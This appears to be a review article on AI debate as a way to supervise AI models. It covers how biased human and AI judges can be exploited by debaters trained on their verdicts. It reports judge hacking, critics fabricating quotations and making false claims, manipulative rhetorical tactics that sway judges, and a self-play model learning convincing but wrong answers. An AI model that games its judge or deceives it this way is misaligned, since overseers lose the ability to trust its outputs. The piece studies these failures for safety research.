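# AI debate with biased judges: designing the rules and training the debaters

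## What is AI debate, and why does it depend on the judge?

AI debate is a method of training AI models in which two models argue over an answer before a judge, either a person or another model, whose verdict sets each debater's reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check. The method depends heavily on the judge because training reinforces whatever wins verdicts. If the judge makes predictable errors, debaters can learn to exploit them and win without being right. Carro, Mester and colleagues call this failure judge hacking in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

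### The supervision problem

Developers teach language models much of their behaviour through feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the first model to score well on those predictions. This works only to the extent that people can tell good responses from bad ones. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that people's preferences also depend on a response's length, its persuasiveness and its agreement with their own views. Training on such preferences can make a model more pleasing without making it more accurate.

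Supervising a model gets harder as its tasks get harder. People can label images themselves, so they can show a model what to do. They can't demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body, but most people can recognise a good one. On harder tasks they can do neither, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but its objection might also be wrong, so someone would have to check that too. In debate, two opposing models argue back and forth in this way, and a person judges the outcome. Irving later told Quanta Magazine that debate began as a variant of earlier work on splitting complex questions into easier ones.

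Judges are least dependable on the tasks that most need such help. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) class many parts of AI safety research as "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

### The 2018 proposal

In the original game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation, and one debater says Alaska while the other says Bali. Bali seems better because it's warmer, until the Alaska debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes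 only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. The judge considers only the line of argument on which the debaters still disagree, rather than the full case for Alaska or Bali.

The central premise of AI debate is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who lies can expect the opponent to expose the lie and win, so both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as an empirical claim, which could hold for some questions and judges but not others.

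They also offer a theoretical reason to think that a weak judge might be enough. They model the judge as a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. H alone can solve the problems in the class P. If H checks an answer x from one powerful model, it can solve the problems in the larger class NP. In a two-turn debate, the first debater wins on question q when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning there is some answer x that H accepts whatever critique y the opponent gives. With a polynomial number of turns and perfect play, debate can solve the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

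For example, suppose one debater states how many primes there are below a million, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent names that half. The first debater splits it again, the opponent again picks the false part, and after about twenty rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. This is far less work than counting all the primes, but the outcome depends on the last test, and if the judge gets it wrong, the wrong debater wins the whole debate.

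The premise therefore assumes that the judge can settle the small dispute at the end, will drop a belief when an argument refutes it, and will ignore features of the arguments that have no bearing on the truth. Irving and colleagues worried particularly about the second assumption. People tend to weigh an argument by what they already believe rather than by its logic (belief bias), so a judge who already accepts a false answer may keep believing it despite any rebuttal. OpenAI conceded in its announcement of the proposal, also called *AI safety via debate* (2018), that people might be poor judges. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, called for experiments on human reasoning and bias to find out whether they are, and Liu and colleagues have since measured how manipulative arguments shift people's verdicts. More recent work still relies on the assumption. Buhl,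 Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list "good human input" among the conditions their argument needs to show that a debate-trained system is safe.

### One training step

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. One step of their simplest form of debate works as follows.

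1. The model, in the role of proposer, reads a problem, reasons privately and writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, now with a critic's instructions, reads the problem and the visible solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model acts as judge. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
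4. The proposer's reward r is the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. With six votes for the proposer, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.
5. The training algorithm updates the model to make better-rewarded solutions and critiques more likely. Both roles share one set of weights, so both contribute to the update. The judge stays as it was.

The fifth step compares outputs with one another. Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, ran a similar procedure with openly available models. They generated eight debates on each problem and subtracted the average reward for a role from each individual reward. Training then made outputs with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Both teams kept the correct answers out of training and used them only to measure how well it had worked.

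The critic is needed only during training. In a companion post with the same title as the Gemini paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026) explain that only the proposer's first answer matters in deployment. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie if this improves the proposer's answers.

### Forms of debate and what researchers compare them with

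In many experiments, the researchers assign the sides. Carro and colleagues gave one debater a true statement to defend and the other a false one. Liu and colleagues had one model accuse the culprit of a detective story and the other accuse an innocent suspect. Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement and lets the researchers know which debater should win. It also departs from the 2018 design, in which debaters choose their own answers, may agree, and never have to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues, who proposed that design, still assigned an honest player and a liar in their small experiment, because if an honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy.

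In proposer-critic debate, the proposer gives the answer it considers best instead of being assigned one. This suits training, because training should improve the answer. Wells and colleagues add the practical reason that when two copies of a model each propose an answer, they often propose the same one and end up arguing over minor points. The critic's freedom to agree with the proposer varies between designs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree or disagree. Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions, but with a reward of 1 − r the critic gains only when the solution is rejected, and by late in training it rarely conceded anything.

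Running debates between models is a different experiment from training the models on the judge's verdicts. Carro and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Elasky and colleagues all ran debates between models that had never been trained this way. Such studies can reveal a judge's weaknesses, but they show little about what debaters will do after thousands of updates against that judge. Wells and colleagues note that simple experiments like these describe only the starting point of training. An exception is the earlier paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), which trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions about stories that the judge could see only through quotations.

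Researchers usually compare debate with alternatives such as consultancy and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In consultancy, one model argues for an answer unopposed. Carro and colleagues use it to imitate RLHF, assigning the consultant the true statement in one run and the false one in another. Elasky and colleagues object that consultancy is artificially weak when a model has to argue for an answer it would not endorse, so their consultant defends its own answer. RLAIF trains a model on rewards from an AI judge. As a baseline for debate, it amounts to the training step above without the critic.

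Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with a reference answer. Kenton and colleagues treat RLVR as an approximate upper limit on how well judge-based methods could perform. RLVR can't replace debate on fuzzy tasks, which have no such check. Even where a check exists, it can miss flaws, such as when a program passes its tests but is impossible to maintain.

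### Bias and noise

Irving and colleagues' first suggestion for dealing with biased judges was a majority vote among several of them. Whether that helps depends on whether the judges' errors are noise or bias. Noise is random, as when one judge misreads a sentence and another loses concentration, so their mistakes point in different directions. Bias is systematic and moves verdicts in a predictable direction for reasons unrelated to correctness.

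An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. If 101 judges decide independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the debater on the wrong side then adopts a style that all the judges find persuasive, and each judge's chance of being right falls to 45%, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. Adding judges makes the majority even less accurate, and with 1,001 judges it is right in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

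Real panels also do worse than the favourable half of this example, because their members tend to make the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, polled one small AI judge repeatedly on a difficult benchmark. It was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. The eight votes in Kenton and colleagues' training step have the same limitation. One model casts all eight, so averaging them reduces chance variation but doesn't remove the model's biases.

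### Why training finds the bias

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge accepts answers 10 percentage points more often when they end with a confident line. The line then adds an average of 0.1 to the reward, whether the answer is right or wrong. Noise may hide this effect in a single debate, but the noise averages out over thousands of debates, so training gradually makes the line more common. This can happen without the debater intending to deceive. Correct answers also earn extra reward, but learning to write a confident sentence is far easier than learning to solve hard problems.

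In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels, then had an honest player and a liar take turns revealing pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9%. The judge's errors on random pixels were spread fairly evenly across the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9. The players searched for pixels that would sway this particular judge, and in doing so found its weaknesses. The rules probably contributed to the clustering, because players could reveal only pixels that formed part of the digit, so an honest player could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

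Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, saw a similar effect in language models without training them. They generated up to twenty answers to each programming problem and kept the one most likely to convince the judge. Without a critic, choosing from more answers raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. The experiment covered only ten problems, but the result fits Brown-Cohen and Kenton's hypothesis that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something in the process prevents it.

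A judge who rarely errs before the debaters are trained may err often afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes the questions people normally answer from those that trained debaters put to them. A judge might err on 2% of the questions people normally answer. If the debaters learn to steer half their disputes into that 2%, the judge will err about half the time. Collecting more votes on the same questions won't help, so the protocol has to lead the judge to different ones.

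When a proposer trains alone, no opponent is there to expose its tricks. Debate adds an opponent, which is supposed to keep the judge from being fooled. But the opponent trains on the same judge, so it can learn tricks too.

### Three meanings of "robust"

A claim that debate is robust to a biased judge can refer to three properties.

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. This measure can mislead, because a judge who accepts every proposal scores 90% if 90% of them are right. Kenton and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares verdicts with the truth on a scale from −1 to 1 and gives no credit for accepting everything. Proposal accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct. The third property, which restates the 2018 premise for training, is that a debater who argues truthfully keeps beating any dishonest strategy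 the opponent can learn.

When debaters are assigned sides, the first and third properties are hard to tell apart, because a verdict is correct exactly when the honest side wins. The two can differ in proposer-critic debates, where a critic can defeat a wrong answer by inventing a flaw. The verdict is then correct even though no honest argument won it. Kenton and colleagues saw critics do something close to this when the judge was deliberately weakened. The critics fabricated quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem.

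Judge accuracy and proposal accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose a proposer solves 60 of 100 problems at the start of training, and the judge accepts 50 of the right answers and rejects 30 of the 40 wrong ones, for 80 correct verdicts. Later the proposer solves 85, but the critic has learned to attack every answer fiercely. The judge now accepts only 34 of the 85 right answers and rejects all 15 wrong ones, so correct verdicts drop to 49. Training still favors right answers, because the judge accepts 40% of them and none of the wrong ones, and the proposer's incentive depends on the gap between those two rates. In a training run with a weak judge, Wells and colleagues observed proposals improving while the judge rejected more and more correct ones. Judge accuracy can also be high when proposals are poor, as when the proposer is nearly always wrong and the judge catches every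 error.

Which property matters most depends on the purpose. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first answer, so proposal accuracy matters most for them. Running debates after deployment to catch bad outputs requires accurate verdicts. Buhl and colleagues need the third property because they infer, as part of their safety argument, that a system that has become good at winning debates is mostly honest.

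## Which biases do people show when they judge debates?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell called for experiments on human judges and pictured debate as amplifying a judge's tendencies. A biased judge who changes course once someone exposes the bias could still produce unbiased debates. But a judge who welcomes anything that supports an existing belief would reward debaters for supplying more of it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, and they did not know whether people are above it.

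They also warned that such experiments can easily mislead. The winning strategy needs to be honest, but debaters without much practice may not have found it, so an honest debater who beats novice liars may still lose to expert ones. In one of their informal trials, on a question in theoretical computer science, a layperson who had sat through the whole debate misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, and so never corrected it.

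AI models could not yet debate in ordinary language in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that people fill every role. Models can now serve as the debaters, and researchers have begun to test how human judges respond to them.

### Detective stories with one manipulated side

Liu and colleagues tested whether an argument's style can win verdicts when the evidence stays the same. They used four short detective stories. For each, the debate was over whether the guilty person was the real culprit or the innocent suspect whom readers of a puzzle website most often believed guilty. Each debate had six speeches, in which both sides laid out facts, then argued, then rebutted. The judges read only the debate, not the story.

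Each story had one plain debate as a baseline. The researchers made the other 64 debates by rewriting one side's argument and rebuttal in a style meant to exploit a bias, leaving the other side's speeches unchanged. Half of the rewrites helped the side accusing the culprit and half helped the side accusing the innocent suspect. The 369 participants, recruited online from 35 countries, judged one debate each and earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict.

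| Targeted bias | What the manipulated side did | Shift toward that side (points) | 95% interval | Judges who identified that side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Added a second supporting reason, with its facts and an explanation | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% |
| Anchoring | Kept measuring later evidence against one fact from its opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% |
| Jargon | Recast ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% |
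| Overlooked fallacies | Relied on a fallacy, such as a straw man or a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% |

Because each tactic served both true and false accusations, the analysis could separate the pull of the tactic from the pull of the truth. Liu and colleagues called the first speaker A and the second B, and modelled the chance that judge i chooses A:

logit P(Yᵢ = 1) = α + βXᵢ

Yᵢ is 1 if the judge chooses A and 0 otherwise. Xᵢ is +1 if A is the manipulated side, −1 if B is, and 0 in a baseline debate. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. α measures how far judges lean toward A regardless of manipulation. β measures how far a manipulation pulls judges toward the side that uses it, and would be zero if manipulation had no effect.

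The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. These correspond to A winning 69.3% of the verdicts when A is the manipulated side and 52.0% when B is. The main result is half of that difference, a shift of 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). Liu and colleagues registered this hypothesis before collecting the data.

None of the four tactics had a statistically significant effect alone. Only 72 to 76 people judged each one, so the estimates are imprecise, and they are too close together to rank. The evidence supports the general claim that manipulative style moved verdicts, but it doesn't show which tactic a protocol should guard against first.

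### What the 8.6 points measure

Manipulation had different effects for the two speakers. In the baseline debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker. That share was 66.9% when the first speaker used a manipulation and 49.7% when the second speaker did. Manipulation therefore gained the second speaker about 21 points over plain argument and gained the first speaker nothing. The statistical model assumes an equal effect for both speakers, so its estimate averages the two. Only 72 people judged baseline debates, so chance may explain part of the imbalance. But training would compare a debater's manipulative speeches with the same debater's plain ones, and the study's evidence on that comparison is much less certain than the headline p-value suggests.

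Liu and colleagues manipulated one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not tell the judge that a dilemma was false or that a technical term added nothing. The original case for debate depends on such replies. The experiment measured how susceptible judges are to a tactic when it goes unchallenged, and a live opponent might reduce the effect.

Liu and colleagues selected debates in a way that probably raised the estimate. Six AI models judged each manipulated debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept the debate only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of debates that had already swayed at least one model. This screening slightly resembles training, which also selects for what works, but the researchers prompted the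 debaters to use these tactics and did not test whether debaters would discover them through training.

The study's shift toward the verbose side isn't clearly an error, because that side gave the judge an additional relevant reason, and a sensible judge might well give that some weight. Verbosity also had the largest estimated effect, but the other three estimates are between 7 and 9 points, so the overall result doesn't depend on verbosity alone.

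The strongest reason for concern is that being right barely helped a debater win. Judges chose the correct side in about 52% of all debates and about 51% of the baseline ones, which is close to guessing, but the side using one of the tactics won about 59% of the time. On these four stories, a debater would have gained more from using a tactic than from being right. This incentive leads to judge hacking, although it partly reflects a task on which even plain debate barely helped.

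The word "compromised" in the paper's title is too strong for this evidence. The experiment found a moderate weakness in people who had one practice round and then read a short debate on one of four hard puzzles, with no live opponent to answer the manipulation. In the text, Liu and colleagues more often write of a vulnerability, which fits better, and add that debate is "not a hopeless endeavor". The finding still matters because training would reinforce a tactic worth several points.

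### Speaking order and the ability to spot manipulation

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any of the tactics. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the baseline debates, the gap was wider, at 75% versus 32%.

Liu and colleagues balanced speaking order across stories but not within them, so the true side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The gap could mean that people favour the first speaker, or that the two stories where the true side spoke first were easier. Among participants who explained their verdicts, the first speaker won 72%, 66%, 71% and 49% of the time in the four stories. A preference for the first speaker would explain the first three figures, but with only four stories this is only a plausible guess. Running each story in both orders would separate the two explanations. The main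 result doesn't have this problem, because every story had manipulations on both sides.

Few judges could tell when they were being manipulated. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported noticing biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side. Those who did had chosen that side less often than the others had (48% against 63%). Awareness may have protected them, or some may have called the side biased because they had already rejected it. The judges who named the manipulated side were also no better than the others at finding the culprit.

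Experience didn't reliably help people judge debates. People who knew the tactic a debater used were just as likely to side with that debater as people who didn't, and people very familiar with mystery puzzles did somewhat worse than those with little familiarity.

Overall, judges who based their verdicts on physical evidence were correct 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges who gave reasons. Most of that advantage came from one story, in which high-heel marks in a carpet identified the thief. In another story, people who cited physical evidence did worse than those who didn't. They also sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time, so a checklist that directs judges to physical evidence might improve accuracy on some cases without making them less swayed by style.

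### Judges who already hold a view

People often come to a debate with an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They gave an initial verdict, then questioned either two debaters over three rounds or a single adviser randomly assigned to argue that the claim was true or false. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, with access to relevant sources. The study covered 448 sessions of each kind.

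Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%, ending about 10 percentage points lower than with debate.

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a session with a single adviser. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Debate improved both groups by about 7 points. The groups differed in how they responded to the adviser, who left mainstream judges 7.5 points less accurate than before and sceptics 5 points more accurate.

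Much of debate's benefit for mainstream judges came from preventing them from giving up correct answers. They switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. When the adviser argued for a false answer to mainstream judges who had started out right, only about 40% of them kept the correct answer. Hearing a second debater contradict the first seems to have given people grounds to resist. Correcting people who were already sure of a wrong answer was harder. Debate changed the minds of a third of them, and the single adviser did at least as well.

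The study is a weaker test of prior belief than its design suggests, because the two groups began with almost the same accuracy, 64% and 62% in the debate sessions. A person's general outlook on COVID-19 was therefore a poor predictor of whether they would misjudge a particular claim, and debate had fewer entrenched errors to correct than the label "sceptic" implies. Carro and colleagues tied each claim more closely to a general belief and found that debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

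Rahman and colleagues also built AI judges by giving GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't, against 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. But the personas did not make GPT-4o judge more like people. Its verdicts matched those of the human judges 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without one, so these personas could not stand in for people in a study of human bias. GPT-4o also played the debaters, so the result may not carry over to debaters much stronger than the judge.

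### How debate can help on average and still be open to manipulation

Both results can hold because the two studies measured different things. Rahman and colleagues compared debate to a single adviser, using debaters that mostly argued from conflicting evidence and rarely appealed to emotion. Their result shows what debate adds when the debaters behave as untrained models do. Liu and colleagues compared one debate with another after changing how one side argued, which shows how far a judge's opinion might shift once debaters change their behaviour.

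Suppose the wrong side in Rahman and colleagues' debates had used a tactic with the same β as in the detective stories, while the right side argued plainly. Accuracy would have dropped from 70% to about 62%, slightly below the judges' accuracy before the debates. If the right side normally won 90% of debates, the same bias would lower accuracy by only about 4 points. These are rough estimates, and no experiment has shown that β carries over from one task to another, but they suggest that a given bias does most harm when the right side has only a small advantage.

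The effect of a tactic also depends on who uses it. In Liu and colleagues' model, two sides that manipulate equally well cancel each other out, so a bias wastes words without changing the winner. A bias does lasting damage if it helps false arguments more than true ones, or if one role in the debate can exploit it more easily than the other. The model has no term for whether a tactic works better for a lie, so its main estimate can't show whether biases favor false arguments. Knowing that would help determine whether an honest debater can withstand a manipulative opponent.

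### Deference, and the questions still open

Debates with assigned sides don't reveal another human weakness, the habit of trusting a system that is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always correct. The questions covered law, surgery and translation from the invented language Lojban. In the main experiment, participants read the model's answer, researched it online, and became more confident in it even when it was wrong.

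In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered questions after chatting with a model. Half of them only chatted, and they were right 69% of the time, while the model alone scored 75%. The other half also read one argument for each possible answer and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. The experiment did not include rebuttals, so the result is only weak evidence about debates that do. But it raises a problem for proposer-critic debate, where the judge knows which answer the proposer believes. A judge who defers to capable models may accept that answer almost regardless of what the critic says. Assigning sides prevents this because neither side's position reveals what the model thinks.

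Psychologists have studied anchoring and similar errors for decades, but mostly on tasks unlike judging debates. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely applied that work to judgements of open-ended text. Their paper *AI alignment is a human problem* puts biased and context-sensitive judgement first among five bottlenecks in human supervision. The other four include limited attention and the difficulty of checking work beyond one's expertise.

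The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of these researchers work, is inviting others to study the problem. AISI's *Cognitive Science* includes the question of whether training should give more weight to confident verdicts. Existing results give reason for caution. In the detective study, judges who reported the highest confidence were right less than half the time. Rahman and colleagues found that people's confidence matched their accuracy better with debate than with a single adviser, but people remained overconfident, especially when they felt surest.

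AISI also wants to know whether more time to reflect improves judgement, and whether people can question a model effectively. The two main studies differ in both respects. Liu and colleagues' judges could click through a debate in little more than a minute and couldn't ask questions, while Rahman and colleagues' judges spent about 11 minutes on each task and questioned the debaters. Rahman's judges were far more accurate, but the studies also differed in subject matter and in the debaters' access to sources, so the comparison doesn't show whether extra time or questioning helped.

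Neither study tried the tactics that AISI cites from earlier OpenAI experiments, in which dishonest human debaters won through ambiguous wording or arguments whose flaw was too hard to find. AISI also asks for experiments on stability, meaning whether small changes to what judges read can produce large changes in their verdicts.

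## Which biases do AI judges show?

In debate training experiments so far, the judge that sets the rewards has been a model, so its biases shape what debaters learn. Researchers have mostly measured these biases on simpler tasks, where a model compares two answers to a question or accepts or rejects a single answer, and no opponent disputes the answers. The results show which biases a debater could exploit, but not how often an opponent would prevent this exploitation.

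### The main biases

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues described three biases in AI judges, which favoured answers that appeared in a certain position, were longer, or had been written by the judge itself. Later researchers added others, and by 2025 a test suite called CALM covered twelve. The five below matter most for debate. In each example, the judge has to decide whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney.

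| Bias | What sways the judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Where an answer appears | "Sydney" wins when it comes first and loses when it comes second |
| Length | The number of words | "Sydney" wins after its author adds two paragraphs about the harbour |
| Self-preference | The judge's own writing, or writing like it | "Sydney" wins because the judge wrote that answer |
| Tone | Confidence or an air of authority | "It is well established that it is Sydney" beats "I believe it is Canberra" |
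| Plausibility | Resemblance to a correct answer | "Sydney" passes because capitals are often the largest city |

Part of the position bias may arise because most language models process text from left to right. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) points out that such a model's reading of the first answer cannot take the second into account. The model can, however, use the first answer when it reads the second.

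Self-preference is hard to measure because the answers a judge prefers as its own may in fact be better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges from several developers on answers by Gemini and Claude models and found that they did not consistently prefer answers from their own model family. In a debate between two copies of one model, self-preference should give neither side an advantage, since both write alike. But a judge related to the debaters may share their mistaken beliefs and so accept a wrong answer.

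### How strong the biases are now

The most current measurements come from Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, changed something that should not matter, and checked whether the verdict changed. Since a judge may also change its verdict when it sees the same prompt twice, they subtracted that rate:

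excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by simple repetition

Comparing how often a judge changes its verdict when the answers are swapped with how often it does so when the same prompt is repeated separates position bias from noise. For two judges from 2024, swapping changed more verdicts than repetition did, by 37 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in 100 for GPT-4o. For five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference was at most 6 in 100. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (February 2026) described models as overwhelmingly preferring the first option, which is no longer true of the newest ones.

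GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while all five of the 2026 models penalized them. Tests that pad only the worse answer miss this bias against padding, because a judge that has it still reaches the right verdict. Lukassen and colleagues found it by padding the better answer too. The bias could hurt a debater whose case is true but complicated.

The newer models reacted to emotional tone and invented citations about as strongly as the older ones. Both cues also swayed typed decision models, which are cheaper to run and return a probability for each option without writing any text. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical typed decision model chose it 42% of the time, down from 99%. But both answers in that test were correct and differed only in clarity, which the rewriting may also have affected. The result therefore shows that tone can override a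 preference for clear writing, which is less worrying than tone leading a judge to accept a falsehood. The reaction to citations is also hard to interpret, because judges tended to distrust them and some were implausible enough to deserve it.

Measurements of length bias conflict even for the same model. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). *Judging the Judges* instead used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. On its scale, zero means no preference and positive scores favour the longer answer. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Norman and colleagues found correlations of only 0.001 and 0.003 for the same Llama and Gemini models, but their judges compared ordinary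 answers, which differ in many ways besides length. The test in *Judging the Judges* is more informative about training, because deliberate expansion is closer to what a debater would learn if longer answers won more often.

Norman and colleagues also showed that consistency is a poor guide to quality. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts when it judged the same items again (a reliability of 0.992), yet it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Order also mattered more on harder questions. Among 16 judges, the median share of verdicts that changed when the order was swapped rose from 9% on a general benchmark to 17% on one with difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions, changing a smaller share of their verdicts on the harder benchmark.

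In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models ranked the arguments in online debates and did best on short ones. Giving them examples and asking them to reason step by step reduced the effect of length. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models favour the side that speaks first or has the more positive label, so calling one debater the "proposer" and the other the "critic" might influence a verdict.

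### Why accurate judges still need bias tests

In a July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues examined whether bias is just a symptom of a weak judge, in which case choosing the most accurate model would be enough. They compared four Qwen3 models of increasing size, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. They tested all eight for bias on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky answer pairs, by reversing the order of the answers and, separately, by adding a fixed piece of harmless padding.

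More accurate judges were less biased. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts when the order changed, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. Its score for sensitivity to padding was 0.547, compared with about 0.13 for theirs. Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and order sensitivity was −0.957. But no judge reached zero. The newest release, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts, the most of any MiniMax model, though it was the most accurate judge on another of the audit's datasets.

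Upgrades did not reliably improve accuracy either. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%, but on a broader dataset the 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the smallest one. No MiniMax release was significantly more accurate than the one before it. The audit covers only two model families, so other upgrades may help more.

Accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong, but not what triggers its errors. When a verdict changes with the order of two answers, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so MiniMax-M2.7 was wrong in at least 7% of the judgments in this test. A training system can randomise the order, which turns that bias into noise. It can't randomise padding or tone, because the debater chooses them, so even a judge that is rarely wrong needs testing for bias from either.

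The software around a judge can also add bias. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts. When the program could not read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. The researchers had not logged how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the large improvement they saw came from the discussion.

### Why a judge may reward plausible answers

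Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, showed how far a model can exploit a judge that has no correct answer to compare with. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and was then trained to produce more answers like those it had accepted. Zhou calls this self-play, although there was no second debater. The required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many errors for training to work on. Zhou tracked true accuracy with a "hidden anchor", an exact comparison with the known answer that neither the judge nor the training process had access to.

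Over two rounds of training that rewarded answers the judge accepted, the share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept everything else the same, acceptance and accuracy did not diverge, so using the judge's verdicts as the reward caused the divergence.

A short formula shows when this can happen. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f of all answers, so its acceptance rate exceeds true accuracy by

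gap = (1 − a)f − am

The danger is greatest where a model is usually wrong. Since f cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. At 20% accuracy it can reach 0.8, and Zhou measured 0.74. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 0.09.

The wrong answers also convinced judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
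|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger relative | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three having to accept | 44% | 55% |

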